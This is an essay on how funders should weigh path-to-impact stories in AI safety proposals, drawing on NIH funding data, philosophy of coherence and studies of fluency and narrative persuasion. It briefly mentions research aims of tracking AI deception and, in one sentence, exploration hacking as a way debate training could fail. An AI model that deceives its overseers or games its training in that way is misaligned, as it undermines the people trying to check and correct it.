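The same argument is much older in medicine. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, told the US government that medical advances often come from "remote and unexpected sources". Senator Harley Kilgore wanted the government to direct research towards social and economic goals instead, and for decades neither side had much data.

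The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Most of its institutes cover a disease or a part of the body, so the institute that funds a grant roughly indicates the grant's intended target. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) traced 153,076 grants between 1980 and 2005 to the papers that acknowledged them, and then to the patents that cited those papers. They counted patents related to any disease, no matter how long the patents took to appear.

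Areas with more money might produce more patents only because they were promising to begin with. To get around this, the researchers used the NIH's funding rules. Scientific committees score the applications, and each institute must fund them in order of rank until its budget runs out. Near the cut-off, luck largely determines how many grants an area receives, so the researchers could compare lucky areas with unlucky ones. An extra $10 million led to about 1.4 more company patents in the intended disease area and 2.2 more in other areas. A simpler estimate without this comparison gave 2.7 and 2.3. Because the two estimates differ on whether most of the patents arose in other areas, it is safer to conclude that about half did.

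But a patent for another disease is not necessarily a surprise. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of a cancer institute funding a study of cell division in frog embryos, which may also help people who study ageing or tissue repair. A biologist could have told the funder this beforehand, and that would have been a path-to-impact story with several possible outcomes. Sampat and Yaqub therefore treat serendipity as "a hypothesis, not a fact". In Sampat's figures, reported by the online law journal Jotwell, nearly half of drugs link back to a grant in a different disease area, but Sampat warns that such a link does not prove that the result was unintended.

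A finer measure gives each side some support. In *Unexpectedness in medical research*, Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) trained software on the NIH's labels for its grants, then used it to label 1.2 million papers from more than 90,000 of those grants. After merging nearly synonymous labels, they found that 58% of the papers had at least one label that the grant lacked, which supports Bush's view, though only 11% had no label in common with the grant, as Kilgore would expect. The researchers add that a label missing from the grant may not have surprised the scientists.

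They also found that grants aimed at a disease produced slightly fewer unexpected labels, as Bush would have predicted. But grants that answered a call for work on a specific problem were a few percentage points more likely to produce a paper with an unexpected label. At least in medicine, giving researchers a target does not seem to stop them from finding other things.

An evaluator may care more about whether a stated target predicts success. In an earlier study by three of the same researchers, about 31% of 365,380 NIH grants produced research that company patents cited, according to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy. The MIT news release *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) gives the share as about 35% for grants aimed at a disease and 30% for the rest. Learning that a grant had an obvious medical target should therefore have raised an evaluator's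 estimate of its chance of success by only a few percentage points. This is the most useful of the medical figures for Ngo's side, though a disease target is a crude proxy for a story. All these scientists had also written proposals that reviewers liked, so the data exclude anyone who made no case at all.

### Paying for people instead of projects

If nobody can foresee where research will lead, a funder might do better to choose good researchers and leave them alone. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) does roughly this. It supports selected biologists for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction, whereas an NIH grant pays for a defined project and comes up for review sooner. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared HHMI's scientists with NIH-funded scientists who had similarly strong records. The HHMI group published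 nearly twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, as expected if they were taking bigger risks.

This is decent evidence that freedom helps proven scientists, but HHMI's scientists also had generous, secure funding and more time to work, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the lack of a project plan helped. HHMI could also judge people by years of published work, while many applicants for AI safety grants are near the start of their careers. A funder who stops asking these applicants for a story may end up relying on reputation or personal connections.

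### Safety research may have a deadline

Azoulay and colleagues found that only a fifth of NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had led to research cited in a patent within ten years. The figure for grants from the early 1990s was heading towards two fifths, so the delay varies, but it is long. Medicine could wait that long, but AI safety researchers may have only a few years before the systems they worry about arrive.

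A deadline can change which of two agendas is better. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a basic agenda has a 40% chance of working eventually, but only an 8% chance of working before the deadline. An applied agenda with a 15% chance of working by the same date is then the better choice.

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made a similar comparison in *Big Picture AI Safety*. Cotra thought that testing models from the outside, where researchers were already making progress, might provide up to 85% of what was needed. People hoped breakthroughs in mechanistic interpretability would provide all of it, but Cotra doubted there was enough time.

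In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Dmitry Vaintrob calls this the most important criticism of the field. He agrees that strange and very capable AI will probably arrive before researchers have even crude internal methods for tracking deception, but he thinks interpretability is further along than critics suppose. He says researchers have moved past the stage of Galileo with a primitive telescope and now resemble the physicists of the early twentieth century, who kept finding new ways to probe atoms without knowing which were fundamental. He also admits that the field may be on the wrong track entirely.

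Vaintrob answers the objection by sketching ways the research could succeed in time, though he stresses that none of them is certain to work. These sketches amount to a path-to-impact story. A defender of basic research can refuse to name its uses, but when time is short they need some reason to think the understanding will come soon enough.

### Understanding can also help the wrong work

The medical discoveries became patents because drug companies were looking for results they could use. AI companies are looking too, and many of them would use an unexpected finding to build a more capable model. If nobody can foresee the benefits of a piece of research, its harms are unforeseeable too. Ngo's examples from the history of science therefore can't show whether an unexpected finding would make AI safer.

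Ngo replied by distinguishing science from engineering. He uses "engineering" to mean trying to build the most powerful system as fast as possible, without necessarily understanding it, and "science" to mean trying to understand systems well enough to predict what the next ones will do. In his comment on Segerie's essay, he also rejected the general rule of holding back useful work for fear that it will encourage others to do something bad.

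Cotra offered an analogy in which cars are driving through fog towards hidden spikes and a cliff, with piles of gold along the way. Clearing the fog lets the drivers go faster to reach the gold, but also lets them see the cliff. Cotra would clear it because the cars are heading for disaster anyway. The interviewer had long worried that general research on AI would speed up its development, but came away convinced that more understanding is good on average.

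The analogy works only if drivers who see the cliff will turn. A company that understands its model better may fix a danger or may sell a better product, and competition pushes it towards the product. Looking back on his essay, Segerie judged that interpretability had not boosted capabilities much so far, and that its tools seemed better at removing abilities than adding them. He would still not be very surprised if it one day led to a way of training models on far less data. The risk of boosting capabilities looks modest for research like this. But "understanding helps" is a poor defence of a project that mainly makes training cheaper, and Cotra also counted work that only adds raw power as harmful.

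### The unplanned research that nobody remembers

Electricity and astronomy are famous because they succeeded. People have forgotten most of the curiosity-driven investigations that led nowhere, so a list of accidental successes exaggerates how often such investigations succeed.

The NIH data show how large this effect can be. Earlier, Sampat and Lichtenberg started from finished drugs and found that more than 40% of those approved between 1988 and 2005 cited an NIH-funded paper. Azoulay and colleagues started from the grants, including those that produced nothing, and found that even after twenty years, fewer than 5% had led to research cited in a patent on an approved drug. Someone who studies only the drugs will think publicly funded research succeeds far more often than it does.

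Defenders can answer that a few large successes may outweigh many failures. On one rough calculation by the same researchers, each dollar of NIH funding led to about $2.34 in drug sales, though they decline to give a rate of return because the value of a patent is hard to estimate. This is a good reason for a government to support a wide range of basic research, but it is much less help to someone evaluating a single proposal. Nobody has made a comparable calculation for AI safety.

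### What a missing story means

The case against asking for stories is strongest for basic research. Training through debate builds on the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Computer scientists developed this theory in the 1980s. Few if any of them could have named the oversight of AI systems as a use for it, and it would have been a mistake to think less of their work for that.

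Applied work is different because its value depends on a particular use. Someone who wants to build debate into an AI company's training runs should be able to say why the company would accept the cost. If they can't, the plan has a gap that later discoveries are unlikely to fill.

In the invented example used earlier, a missing story cut the chance of success from 20% to about 5%, a drop that might be realistic for applied work. For basic research, suppose instead that 60% of the successes and 70% of the failures began without a story. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.86, and a missing story lowers the chance of success only from 20% to about 18%.

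Evaluators still need some way to judge basic research, and Ngo's standard suggests asking which question the work will answer and how the researchers would find out if they were wrong. He cited Epoch AI, a group that measures trends in AI, as an example of solid fundamental research, and contrasted it with some of Open Philanthropy's reports, which he found too high-level to be robust.

The boundary between basic and applied work is blurred, and an applicant with a weak path-to-impact story has a reason to call a project basic. An evaluator can check that label against the rest of the proposal. If the applicant asks for money because the work will make the next generation of models safer, they have claimed a use and a date, and the evaluator can reasonably ask how the research will achieve that in time.

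## Does a story's coherence make it more probable?

Suppose the applicant answers with a story in which every link supports the others. Logic partly determines how much this coherence should raise an evaluator's confidence. Philosophers have studied the question since the 1940s, mostly by asking when agreement between witnesses shows that they are telling the truth.

### Coherence and probability are different quantities

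In 1999 the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed a simple measure of how well claims fit together. It divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities, which is the chance that all would be true if they were unrelated. For two claims A and B:

> coherence = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

A score of 1 means the truth of one claim doesn't change how likely the other is. A higher score means each claim makes the other more likely, and a score of 0 means they can't both be true.

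Two links in the debate story are that training on debates makes models more truthful, and that this truthfulness carries over to tasks nobody checks. If an evaluator gives each link a probability of 0.1 and gives both together a probability of 0.08 (these figures are invented), the pair's coherence score is 0.08 / (0.1 × 0.1), or 8. Two dull predictions are that AI companies will still pay people to rate answers next year, and that the next published experiment on debate will be in English. If these are independent and each has a probability of 0.9, the pair scores only 1. But the chance that both predictions are true is 0.81, about ten times the chance that both debate links hold.

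The formula makes such cases unavoidable. Two claims can score at most 1 divided by the probability of the likelier one, so a pair can score 8 only if neither claim has a probability above 12.5%. Two claims that each have a probability of 90% can't score above 1.11, even if they are always both true or both false.

Coherence still matters, because the probability that all the links hold is the product of their separate probabilities multiplied by the coherence score. If the two debate links were unrelated, there would be a 1% chance that both hold, and their fit raises this to 8%. But the evaluator has to get the separate probabilities from another source, and if they are low enough, the story will be improbable however well it fits together.

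The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes an alternative to Shogenji's measure. This alternative divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. It gives the debate links a score of 0.67 and the dull predictions 0.82, which reverses the ranking. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of coherence, so two evaluators who disagree about which of two stories is more coherent may both be right.

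### Adding detail to a story

Adding a claim to a story can make it more coherent and less probable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you hear that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly. These two claims fit together badly until you hear that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims are more coherent than the first two, but they can't be more probable, because all three are true only if the first two are.

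Similarly, a proposal might claim that AI companies will adopt debate and also that debate will make training slower and more expensive. These claims fit badly together. The author can repair this by adding that regulators will require debate. The story then makes more sense, but it also depends on regulators acting.

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued from cases of this kind that coherence is not a guide to truth. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson replied that Klein and Warfield ignored where the claims come from. Suppose Jane says Tweety is a bird, Carl says Tweety can't fly, and Rick, who has spoken to neither, says Tweety is a penguin. Rick's report is a reason to believe Jane and Carl. Given all three reports, the three claims together can be more probable than the first two were when only Jane and Carl had spoken. In the proposal, however, the sentence about regulators comes from the same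 author as the rest, so it isn't an independent report that supports the other claims.

### When agreement is good evidence

The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic case in 1946, in which several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Suppose there is a 1% chance that John committed a robbery. Each witness would name John half the time if he were guilty and 5% of the time if he were innocent. The probability that he is guilty is about 9% after one witness names him, 50% after two, and 91% after three. None of the witnesses is very reliable, but three of them would rarely make the same mistake by chance.

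This works only if each witness is at least slightly credible. Laurence BonJour, who defended a theory of knowledge based on coherence, argued in 1985 that enough agreement between independent witnesses would be sufficient even if none were credible individually. Michael Huemer and Olsson later proved him wrong, on the standard definition of independence. If a witness is just as likely to name John when he is innocent as when he is guilty, the likelihood ratio is 1, and multiplying any number of such ratios still gives 1.

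The witnesses must also be independent. Bovens and Hartmann (2006) define this strictly in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*. Under their definition, whether a witness reports something depends only on whether it is true, not on other facts or other witnesses' reports. If the second and third witnesses only repeat the first, the probability of John's guilt stays at 9%. Olsson (2005) writes in *The Impossibility of Coherence* that agreement has no effect on the likelihood of truth if the witnesses "have fudged their story into agreement".

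The links of a path-to-impact story fail this test because one author or team chose each of them to fit the others. An author who notices that link 4 doesn't follow from link 3 will rewrite one of them, so the finished links would fit together whether or not they were true. They are more like six sentences from one witness than testimony from six witnesses. If the author knows a great deal, the story deserves some trust because of that knowledge, not because its links fit together. Help from colleagues or the funder's staff can improve the fit without adding an independent source.

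Agreement between the parts of a story would mean more if the evidence for each part came from people who had not coordinated. One laboratory might find that truthful debaters usually beat liars before a weak judge. A second, with no stake in debate, might find that models trained to be truthful on easy questions stay truthful on hard ones. A survey of AI companies might show that they would accept the extra cost. Any of these results could have contradicted the story, so it would be impressive if they all supported it.

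Philosophers also object to relying on coherence alone because, for any coherent set of beliefs, there may be an equally coherent set that contradicts it. The two plans for interpretability tools are an example, since one uses the tools during training and the other keeps them out of it. If only one of the plans can be right, they can't both have a probability above 50%, however coherent they are.

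### Two impossibility results

Greater coherence does not guarantee greater probability, even when the witnesses are independent and credible. Bovens and Hartmann proved this for any measure of coherence that depends only on the probabilities of the claims and can rank any two sets of them. They imagined two sets of three claims, with each claim reported by a separate, equally reliable source. Before any reports arrive, both sets have a 5% chance of being entirely true, but they differ in how the other 95% is divided among the ways they could be wrong.

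| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| Chance that all are true after reports from good sources | 61% | 65% |
| Chance that all are true after reports from poor sources | 17% | 15% |

Good sources here report a false claim a tenth as often as a true one, and poor sources report a false claim half as often as a true one. Good sources rarely make two mistakes, so the main danger is a single false claim, which is more common in set 1. Poor sources make two mistakes fairly often, which makes set 2 less likely to be true. A measure that ranks set 1 as more coherent therefore gives the wrong order for good sources, and one that ranks set 2 higher gives the wrong order for poor sources.

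Olsson reached a similar conclusion from a simpler case, in which two independent witnesses say the same thing. Each is either perfectly reliable or guessing, and nobody knows which. If they agree on something unlikely, that suggests they are reliable, because two guessers would rarely both guess it. But if nearly all witnesses are guessers, the claim's low initial probability matters more.

In Olsson's formula, which of two claims ends up more probable after witnesses agree can depend on how reliable the witnesses are. Suppose one claim starts with a probability of 10% and another with 30%, and two witnesses support each. If each witness has an 80% chance of being reliable, their agreement raises the first claim to 99.5% and the second to 98.9%. If each has only a 5% chance, the first rises to 21% and the second to 37%. Shogenji's measure gives the first pair of reports a score of 10 and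 the second a score of 3.3 in both cases, so the higher score matches the more probable claim only when the witnesses are more reliable. Olsson proved that every measure has this problem unless it gives all such pairs the same score, in which case it can't help us choose between them.

An evaluator comparing two proposals is in a worse position than this, because the authors may differ in reliability and the evaluator usually has only a rough idea of how reliable each one is.

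### How defenders of coherence reply

Some defenders reject an assumption behind the proofs. Huemer thinks the standard definition of independence is wrong. Others would hold more things equal when comparing two sets, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this could make the link between coherence and truth hold by definition. Bovens and Hartmann themselves would give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. A doctor can easily see that symptoms which all suggest one disease fit together better than symptoms that rarely occur together, but many sets are too mixed to compare this way.

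Other defenders accept the proofs but argue that coherence is still a useful rule of thumb. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent of two sets of claims was usually also the more probable, on almost all the established measures of coherence. Hartmann later returned to the question with Trpin in *Why Coherence Matters* (2023). They generated random sets of two to seven claims and tested whether four measures of coherence could separate the sets that were entirely true from those containing a falsehood. All four did better than guessing, but their overall averages stayed below 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They conclude that coherence is probably "our best available guide to truth" when more direct evidence is lacking.

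Hartmann and Trpin's simulations are the best recent case for trusting coherent stories, but they depend on a condition that many proposals don't meet. Because fairy tales are coherent too, Hartmann and Trpin gave every claim a true piece of evidence that made it more likely. A proposal comes close to this if it cites a sound result for each link, but the simulations don't support a proposal that only argues from one link to the next.

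Shogenji came to think that more coherent sets of claims tend to be more probable only because high coherence is a sign of stronger evidence for each claim (*Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, 2007). If this is right, evaluators who have already examined the evidence for each link in a story should not raise their estimate because the links fit together well. Fit would still be useful to an evaluator who hasn't had time to examine the evidence, provided that the author had some and didn't just edit the links until they matched.

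### The most satisfying explanation may not be the likeliest

A story can also be attractive because it would explain so much if it were true. The philosopher of science Peter Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation from the "loveliest", which is the one that would give the most understanding. *Inference to the Best Explanation* (Lipton 2005) lists features that may make an explanation lovely: it covers many kinds of phenomena, is precise, describes a mechanism, unifies things that seemed separate, or simplifies our picture of the world. An agenda in which one discovery about trained models ends deception, misuse and faulty training signals is lovelier than one in which three teams each work on one of these problems, but that doesn't make it more likely to succeed.

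Lipton believed that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, often sensibly. But he wrote in his book that likeliness is "relative to the total available evidence", while loveliness is not, or not in the same way (quoted in Apologetics 315's *Book Review*, 2010). A new experiment can make an explanation much less likely without making it any less lovely.

Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, go further and argue that explanatory merit is no evidence at all once the facts are known. In their example, you use the share of heavy smokers among many lung cancer patients to estimate how likely it is that a particular patient smoked heavily. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the desire to smoke and the cancer. If he were right, smoking would not explain the cancer, but the share of heavy smokers would be the same. So learning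 that smoking does explain the cancer gives you no reason to change your estimate.

Other philosophers dispute this. McCain and Poston, in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, argue that an explanation that doesn't raise a probability can still make it more resilient, meaning less likely to change when new evidence arrives. Nevin Climenhaga argued that the thesis gives the wrong answer in a slightly different smoking case, but Roche and Sober deny this in *Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation?* The debate has continued for years and remains unsettled.

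An evaluator of AI safety agendas mostly doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it is about hypotheses that would explain something already observed. Roche and Sober point out that if you have no idea whether an event occurred, the fact that a hypothesis would explain it is no evidence for the hypothesis. A path-to-impact story explains a future fall in risk that nobody has observed. Believing the story because it would explain that fall is like concluding that someone smokes because smoking would explain a cancer they may never get.

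The dispute does matter for parts of a story that explain existing results. If truthful debaters have already won in experiments, a proposal might explain this by saying that lies are harder to defend under questioning. On McCain and Poston's view, such an explanation, if good, could be a reason to keep believing link 1 after one disappointing experiment.

### How far a story should move an estimate

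A coherent story is still some evidence if failing agendas have one less often than successful ones. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 imaginary agendas, or 5%, would work, and that 95% of those have a coherent story, compared with 60% of the rest. Then 1,235 agendas have a coherent story, and 95 of them would work. That is 7.7%, about one and a half times the original 5%. Of the 765 agendas without a coherent story, only 5 would work, which is 0.65%, less than a seventh of the original 5%.

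If polished stories become common enough that 90% of the failing agendas have one, both having a story and lacking one become weaker evidence. An agenda with a story now has a 5.3% chance of working, almost the same as before the evaluator read the story. An agenda without one has a 2.6% chance, because a missing story is now only twice as common among the failures as among the successes.

For a coherent story to raise the chance from 5% to 50%, no more than about 5% of failing agendas could have one. That is hard to believe when authors can revise a story until it fits. A modest experiment could raise the chance more than the story does in these examples. Suppose a test of the debate agenda's first link would succeed 80% of the time if the agenda were going to work, and 20% of the time if it were not. A success would raise the chance from 5% to about 17%.

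## Do fluent and well-told accounts win more belief than they deserve?

These calculations assume an evaluator who gives a story the weight it deserves as evidence. Real readers also respond to how familiar a claim sounds, how satisfying an explanation feels and how well a narrative holds their attention, and a writer can achieve all three for an agenda that will fail. Psychologists have tested these influences in hundreds of experiments. Some of the effects have held up in large studies, while others have shrunk or disappeared.

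### Claims people have met before

In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked college students to rate their confidence in each claim on a list of 60 plausible claims. Few students would have known whether the claims were true. One, according to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, was that when a man in Malaysia goes to jail for drunkenness, his wife goes too. The students gave ratings three times, two weeks apart, and some claims came up every time. They became more confident in the repeated claims, whether true or false, but not in the others.

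People tend to rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They usually explain it by fluency. A familiar sentence is easier to process, and people take the ease as a sign of truth. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies and found a difference of about half a standard deviation. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak results were rarer than expected, probably because some went unpublished, and correcting for this gave an effect of 0.37 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen repeated statement would be rated truer than a randomly chosen new one roughly 60% of the time, instead of 50%.

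*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) also found the effect, in a study whose plan a journal had approved before the researchers collected any data. They tested 567 people immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month, and found the effect each time. On average, people rated repeated statements 4.52 for truth and new ones 4.14.

Seeing a statement once before is enough to make it seem truer, and further exposures add to the effect. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people some statements as many as 27 times, and perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions. Paraphrases seem to work as well as exact copies, although few studies have used them. Evaluators may therefore be affected without noticing. They might read in a funder's call for proposals that today's AI systems can help to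 align the next ones, then read it again in several applications and a blog post, and by the tenth version the claim may feel like an established result.

Most of these experiments used trivia, however, and the effect was only 0.17 for news headlines. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.47 among people who had first read the statements passively, but only 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero, among people who had to judge each statement's truth when they first saw it. The protection from judging truth at first sight seems to fade after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

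### Print that is easy or hard to read

If ease persuades people, sources of ease other than repetition should persuade them too. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements each, such as "Osorno is in Chile", shown on a white screen in colours that were either easy or moderately hard to see. The students called the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones slightly more often. The effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations.

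The finding that people are more likely to believe statements shown in high-contrast colours has not held up well. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them any truer. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with earlier ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

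How a claim is worded may affect belief more than how legibly it is printed. In an experiment described by Reber and Unkelbach (2010) in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, people found "Birds of a feather flock together" truer than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". Vogel, Silva and colleagues, in *Truth Is in the Mind, but Beauty Is in the Eye*, note recent evidence that judgments of truth depend more on how easily people grasp a meaning than on how easily they see the words. Better sentences might therefore make an applicant's account more believable, though a better font would help little.

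The opposite idea, that hard-to-read text makes people reason better, also became popular. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Of the students who read them in a clear font, 90% made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those who read them in a small, faint font. Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues later combined this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, and found that the font made no difference to how many puzzles people solved. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* tested 76 students on 64 logical arguments, and the half who read them in a light grey italic script reasoned worse. These results suggest that funders won't make reviewers more careful by making proposals harder to read.

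### Explanations that satisfy without explaining

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes a bad explanation more attractive. They described 18 psychological findings, including that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation for this finding was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. In some versions the researchers added that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which didn't explain it.

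The added neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students in a neuroscience class. It had no such effect on 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with it. A safety proposal can also contain technical language that explains little. For instance, the invented claim "Debate makes models truthful because it strengthens the components that represent truth" mostly repeats link 3 in terms of a model's parts, though it sounds like a mechanism.

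Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the test in a preregistered online study of 430 people. Neuroscience raised ratings among people with little expertise, and the benefit shrank as expertise increased. In the classroom, where 887 biology and biochemistry students rated an explanation of the finding about known facts between 2008 and 2022, neuroscience instead lowered ratings of the good explanation. On a scale from -2 to 2, it averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad explanation stayed near zero either way. Results varied so much between yearly classes that the pattern settled only after about 400 students, far more than Weisberg's team had tested in any of its groups.

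A meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which Väth and colleagues cite, found that adding neuroscience to an explanation had a real but mild effect on how people judged it, about 0.25 standard deviations on average. The neuroscience raised people's satisfaction with the explanation, or their sense of understanding it, by 0.28, but raised their agreement with its conclusion by only 0.09. A reviewer who scores a proposal on how well it explains its impact may therefore be more easily misled than one who has to write down a probability of success.

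The evidence for related claims is weaker. *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes on Credibility* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) reported three preregistered studies in which jargon from more basic sciences did not generally make explanations more credible. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* found little support for the earlier belief that pictures of brains are especially persuasive, which it traced to two widely cited studies.

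Length and complexity can also make an explanation more attractive. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found among 322 people that longer explanations were more satisfying, and that including neuroscience separately increased satisfaction. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people also prefer explanations with more causes. Comparing explanations side by side helps, but not always. When 255 people in the 2015 experiments compared good and bad explanations, they usually chose the good one, but *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that they did not when only the bad one contained neuroscience.

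### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Evaluators often have to write explanations as well as read them, for instance when they set out how a grant is supposed to reduce risk. Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Before the 1976 American presidential election, for example, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave the victory it had imagined a higher chance than the other group did.

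Koehler thinks this happens because people who explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true, then ask how well it fits what they know. While doing this, they aren't looking for reasons it might be false. Someone who explains how debate would make models honest has to imagine honest models and work out how training could have produced them. By the end, they can picture success vividly but may not have thought about exploration hacking.

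Tešić and Hahn write that research has consistently shown explanations to increase confidence in what they explain. The direction of the effect therefore seems clear, but its size is less certain, because most of the studies in Koehler's review predate the practice of registering study plans in advance, and unpublished weak results may affect them too. The effect could also mislead the people who try hardest to be fair, such as a funder's employee who spends weeks helping an applicant improve a story and assumes throughout that it is true.

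### Evidence in the order of a story

Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied how jurors turn evidence into narratives. In an experiment they published in 1988, about 130 students acted as jurors in a murder case. Everyone received the same evidence, but Pennington and Hastie varied its order. Story order followed the events as they happened, while witness order followed the testimony at the original trial, which jumped about in time.

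| Prosecution evidence | Defence evidence | Jurors voting guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

A difference of 47 percentage points from order alone is very large, but each group had only about 32 people, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 70 points. In the two middle rows, where both sides had a story or neither did, the verdicts were nearly the same.

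If a funder requires a path-to-impact story from every applicant, no applicant is the only one with a narrative, but the case for an agenda and the case against it are still rarely in the same form. The applicant describes the route to success from beginning to end, while the objections are scattered across papers, comments and critics' memories. Each proposal therefore resembles the top row of the table, with a story on one side and scattered testimony on the other.

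Absorbing stories can also make readers less critical. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called this absorption "transportation" and measured it in four experiments in 2000. One of their texts described a psychiatric patient who murders a little girl in a shopping centre. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to those the story implied, and labelling the text as fact or fiction generally made no difference. In an experiment with 69 people, absorbed readers also marked fewer "false notes", or passages that rang untrue.

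People who already agree with a story may find it easier to get absorbed in it, so these correlations could exaggerate its influence. Green and Brock partly addressed this in their last experiment, with 258 people, by giving some readers instructions that made absorption harder. Those readers' beliefs moved less. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard later pooled 37 studies of how narratives affect beliefs and found a small average correlation, 0.17, with effects across many topics. That estimate comes mostly from stories with characters and emotions, so it may apply better to scenarios about AI catastrophes, which often have both, than to a six-link argument about training methods, which has neither.

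### When ease is a fair sign of truth

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately made ease independent of truth. Outside the laboratory, the two may go together. A coherent argument, for example, is easier to follow than an incoherent one, and *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* accepts that it may deserve more belief for that reason. But people notice the ease more than its source, so they respond in much the same way to an argument that is easy to follow because it is valid and one that is easy to follow because they have heard it before.

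Reber and Unkelbach defend the habit of trusting ease. They start from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability that a fluent statement is true:

> P(true given fluent) = P(fluent given true) × P(true) / [P(fluent given true) × P(true) + P(fluent given false) × P(false)]

They count only statements that a person has come across before, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally fluent. The formula then reduces to P(true), the share of those statements that are true. If a statement is fluent, the person has probably come across it before, and if most of the statements the person comes across are true, this one probably is too.

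In Reber and Unkelbach's main example, 90% of familiar statements are true, and people accept 60% of familiar statements without being able to tell the true ones from the false ones. They are then right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), which is better than guessing. The 60% comes from an experiment with 71 students. The 90% is an assumption, which Reber and Unkelbach support with two arguments. The first is that the Great Pyramid, for example, has one true height and countless false ones, so people should hear the true figure more often than any particular false one. The second is that people mostly say what they believe, and encyclopedias contain few errors.

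One of their reviewers showed how much the result depends on which statements are included. Suppose we include every possible statement, and only one in 1,000 is true. Suppose also that a third of the true statements are fluent, but only one in 1,000 of the false ones are. A fluent statement is then about 250 times as likely to be true as a statement picked at random, but its chance of being true is still only about 25%.

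### Why untried research is different

Parts of a proposal meet Reber and Unkelbach's condition. When an applicant describes how developers train language models, or says that computer scientists have studied interactive proofs since the 1980s, other people have had many chances to correct mistakes, so a familiar claim of this kind is probably true. Reber and Unkelbach also cite experiments in which people process groups of related words more easily than unrelated ones, even when they haven't noticed the relation. A passage that is unexpectedly hard to follow may therefore contain a contradiction. But a passage that is easy to follow can contain one too, as the easier to read of the two invented lie-detector proposals did.

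The condition fails for the links that matter most, because they are forecasts. Nobody yet knows whether truthfulness learned in debates will carry over to tasks that nobody checks. No experiment has ruled out the false versions of this claim, so people may repeat a false one as often as a true one. Applicants can be sincere and still be wrong. If only one in five such forecasts came true (an invented figure), people who accepted 60% of the familiar ones, true and false alike, would judge 44% of them correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin.

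*Truth feels easy* tested whether true statements feel easier to process than false ones, in five experiments with 712 participants. People judged true statements easier to read, but a larger preregistered replication showed that this didn't hold for statements whose truth they didn't know. The ease depended on what they believed. If an untested research idea feels easy to process, that may therefore show only that it agrees with what evaluators already think.

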